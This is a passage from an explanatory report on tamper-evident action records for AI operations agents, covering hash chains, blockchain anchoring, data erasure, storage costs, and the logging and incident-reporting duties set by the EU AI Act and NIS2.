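The chain missed changes to the last event because there is no later entry to check it against. The Merkle tree catches these changes only if the attacker can't also replace the batch's stored hashes. An attacker can also fork a log by writing two different continuations of it and showing them to different people. Each continuation is internally consistent, so people can detect the fraud only by comparing what they were shown with something outside the log.

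These results largely follow from the mathematics. None of the attacks kept an event from reaching the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest that specially protected hardware could make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

The recorder is fast and compact. In the study's measurements, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The protection therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the study's abstract says that the system "adds" the full totals. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close and sign a batch, but even that is negligible next to a model call that lasts seconds.

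Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one test, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. A team could get this benefit without hashes.

#### Whether the blockchain adds anything

For most operations teams, an independent log keeper would probably do the same job as a blockchain. The fork test needed a copy of Rₜ that the attacker couldn't change, and any outside party could have held it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested no such alternative, so their experiment can't show that a blockchain is better. They write that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have agreed on an auditor.

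*NovaFabric* (2026) describes one such design for AI agents. The design signs the record of each session and adds a timestamp from a trusted authority and an append-only Merkle log. The underlying methods are decades old. Certificate Transparency applies them across the internet to publicly log the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

A blockchain helps most when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Suppose one company's agent asks another's to make a repair, the repair causes an outage, and each company suspects the other of rewriting its log. If both had published hashes of their log entries on a blockchain, anyone with the entries could check them for changes. Companies that connect their agents under a contract, as AWS and New Relic presumably do, could instead name a log keeper in the contract.

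*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues for blockchain anchoring because an append-only log that the operator runs still requires trust in the operator. An outside log keeper also meets that objection if it is really independent. If the keeper handles the agent's traffic, as Dai and colleagues' ledger does, it can also detect missing events, which a blockchain that receives only hashes can't do.

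Cost isn't a serious obstacle. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The delay before publication matters more. The invented incident has eight events, so a recorder with batches of 100 might wait for a dozen similar incidents before publishing anything. Until then, someone in control of the log could rewrite it undetected. The recorder should close a batch at the end of each incident, or every minute or so during a long one.

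### Secrets, personal data and storage

The data that makes a record useful can also make it dangerous to keep. An agent that reads a configuration file may copy a password into its record, and one that reads system logs may copy customers' names and addresses. Data protection law may require a company to delete personal data, but deleting an entry from a hash-chained record breaks the chain.

The usual solution is to put a hash of each tool result in the chain and store the encrypted result separately. When the result expires, the company destroys it or its decryption key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, clears the encrypted content after a set period, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still passes its check, and the record still shows that each decision was made and what its outcome was.

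Deleting a key erases the data only if nobody can recreate the key. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so an auditor can read a few events without reading the rest. The recorder calculates these keys from a batch key, so anyone with the batch key can recreate them. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. But the recorder also calculates the batch key from a master secret, so anyone who still has the master secret can recreate the batch key. A separate random key for each event would avoid the problem.

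A hash can also reveal short or predictable data. Someone with the hash of a phone number could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random value along with the data.

Passwords are better left out of the record, and the logging software can replace each one with a visible marker. The team should also change any password that reached the model.

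Deleting tool results as soon as possible protects customers but can leave investigators without the evidence they need. If the online shop deleted tool results after 30 days and the checkout team noticed a recurring slowdown on day 45, the team could use the chain to prove that step 4 had a result but could not see what it was. A team can reduce this risk by suspending deletion for any incident under investigation and by keeping the results behind every repair longer than results from investigations that changed nothing.

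The records take up relatively little storage. The platform with 60,000 runs a day would need about 5 terabytes for six months of records if it stored each message once. An independent ledger would add roughly 5 to 14 terabytes, based on Dai and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5. In those runs, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked and actually took up 2.78 times as much.

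Sampling saves space but can hide gaps in the record. If the logging software discards nine runs in ten before they reach the chain, the chain will still pass its check. The software should at least log a numbered entry for every discarded run, so that investigators can tell it from a run that never happened.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

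| Provision | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

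The retention period must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

Under Article 12, the logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications and for monitoring the system in use. The article lists required fields only for some biometric systems, so it leaves open whether an operations agent's log must include the full result of a query such as step 4. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe hash chains or a blockchain either.

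Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, the point most likely to include an operations agent. Someone affected by an outage would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if the agent were high-risk.

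The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left all these provisions unchanged but postponed the logging duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

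Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could matter greatly for operations agents because their suppliers often replace the underlying model, and the amended Act doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### When an operations agent is a safety component

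Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An operations agent is high-risk under this point only if it works on one of these and is a safety component.

The Act's introductory text defines critical digital infrastructure using a list in another EU law. The list includes cloud services, data centres and public communications networks, but not online shops, so the agent in the invented incident isn't high-risk under point 2, however much it may do without approval.

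The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property.

Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, convenience or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Act's introductory text lists a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as an example that qualifies, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The definition might apply to four agents as follows.

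| Agent | Likely answer |
| --- | --- |
| Finds slow database queries for a cloud provider, read-only | Not a safety component, if slow queries endanger nobody |
| Interprets fire alarms in a data centre, read-only | A safety component, because its purpose is to protect people and property |
| Suggests how to reroute a phone network that carries emergency calls | Unclear, because an engineer could catch a dangerous mistake |
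| Reroutes the same network without approval | More likely a safety component, because its mistake could cut off emergency calls |

An agent whose purpose is safety can be high-risk whether or not it has permission to act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that only a system's intended purpose matters, and that human involvement doesn't prevent it from being high-risk. The fire alarm agent would therefore be high-risk even if a person made every decision.

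Whether an agent needs permission to act can matter when its purpose is to keep a service running. An agent that suggests changes can do harm only if someone follows its advice, while one that reroutes the network itself can cut off emergency calls directly, so it is easier to argue that the second agent's failure would endanger people. But engineers often approve mistakes, so an approval step doesn't rule out danger.

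What an agent is permitted to do also matters under Article 6(3), which excludes some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, including those that only prepare for a human assessment. The provider of a read-only diagnostic agent could try to rely on this exception, and would have to document why it applied. An agent that carries out its own repairs does more than prepare for an assessment.

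These are interpretations, and no court appears to have ruled on such a case. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and date from May 2026, two months before the EU adopted the new definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is unclear whether "property" includes data. If it does, many more agents could qualify, since a wrong repair can destroy a company's records.

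### Incident reports and logging standards

Some companies have to explain outages to the authorities whether or not an AI was involved. Under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, cloud providers, data centres and many other companies must report significant incidents. National laws implement its deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within a month of that notification, including the likely root cause and the measures taken

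If an agent made the repair, the company may need an action record of the kind described here to explain what happened, although NIS2 doesn't require one. A final report based only on the agent's ticket could name C-118 as the cause of the invented slowdown and omit D-42.

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents that their systems cause. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days, or two days for infrastructure disruption. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A provider that replaced the model or cleared its logs before then could breach this rule.

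Technical standards may eventually show companies how to meet Article 12. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, reached its final draft stage on 28 August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval on 29 September. Following a European standard can create a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act, but only after the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal. Companies can also comply in other ways.

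| Document | Status | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | In force, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems |
| NIS2 reporting rules | In force through national laws | Binding for the companies they cover |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft, May 2026 | Not binding |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, August 2026 | Voluntary |
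| prEN 18229-1 | Awaiting approval, September 2026 | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance if listed |
| Internet standards group's draft on agent identity | Work in progress, September 2026 | None |

The last document requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but Zhao points out that its requirements apply only to software that claims to follow it. OpenTelemetry's conventions and Singapore's logging guidance are also voluntary. A customer can make any of them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. For a company like the online shop, which falls outside the Act's logging duties, a contract may be the only way to ensure that its agent's supplier keeps the result of a query like the one in step 4.
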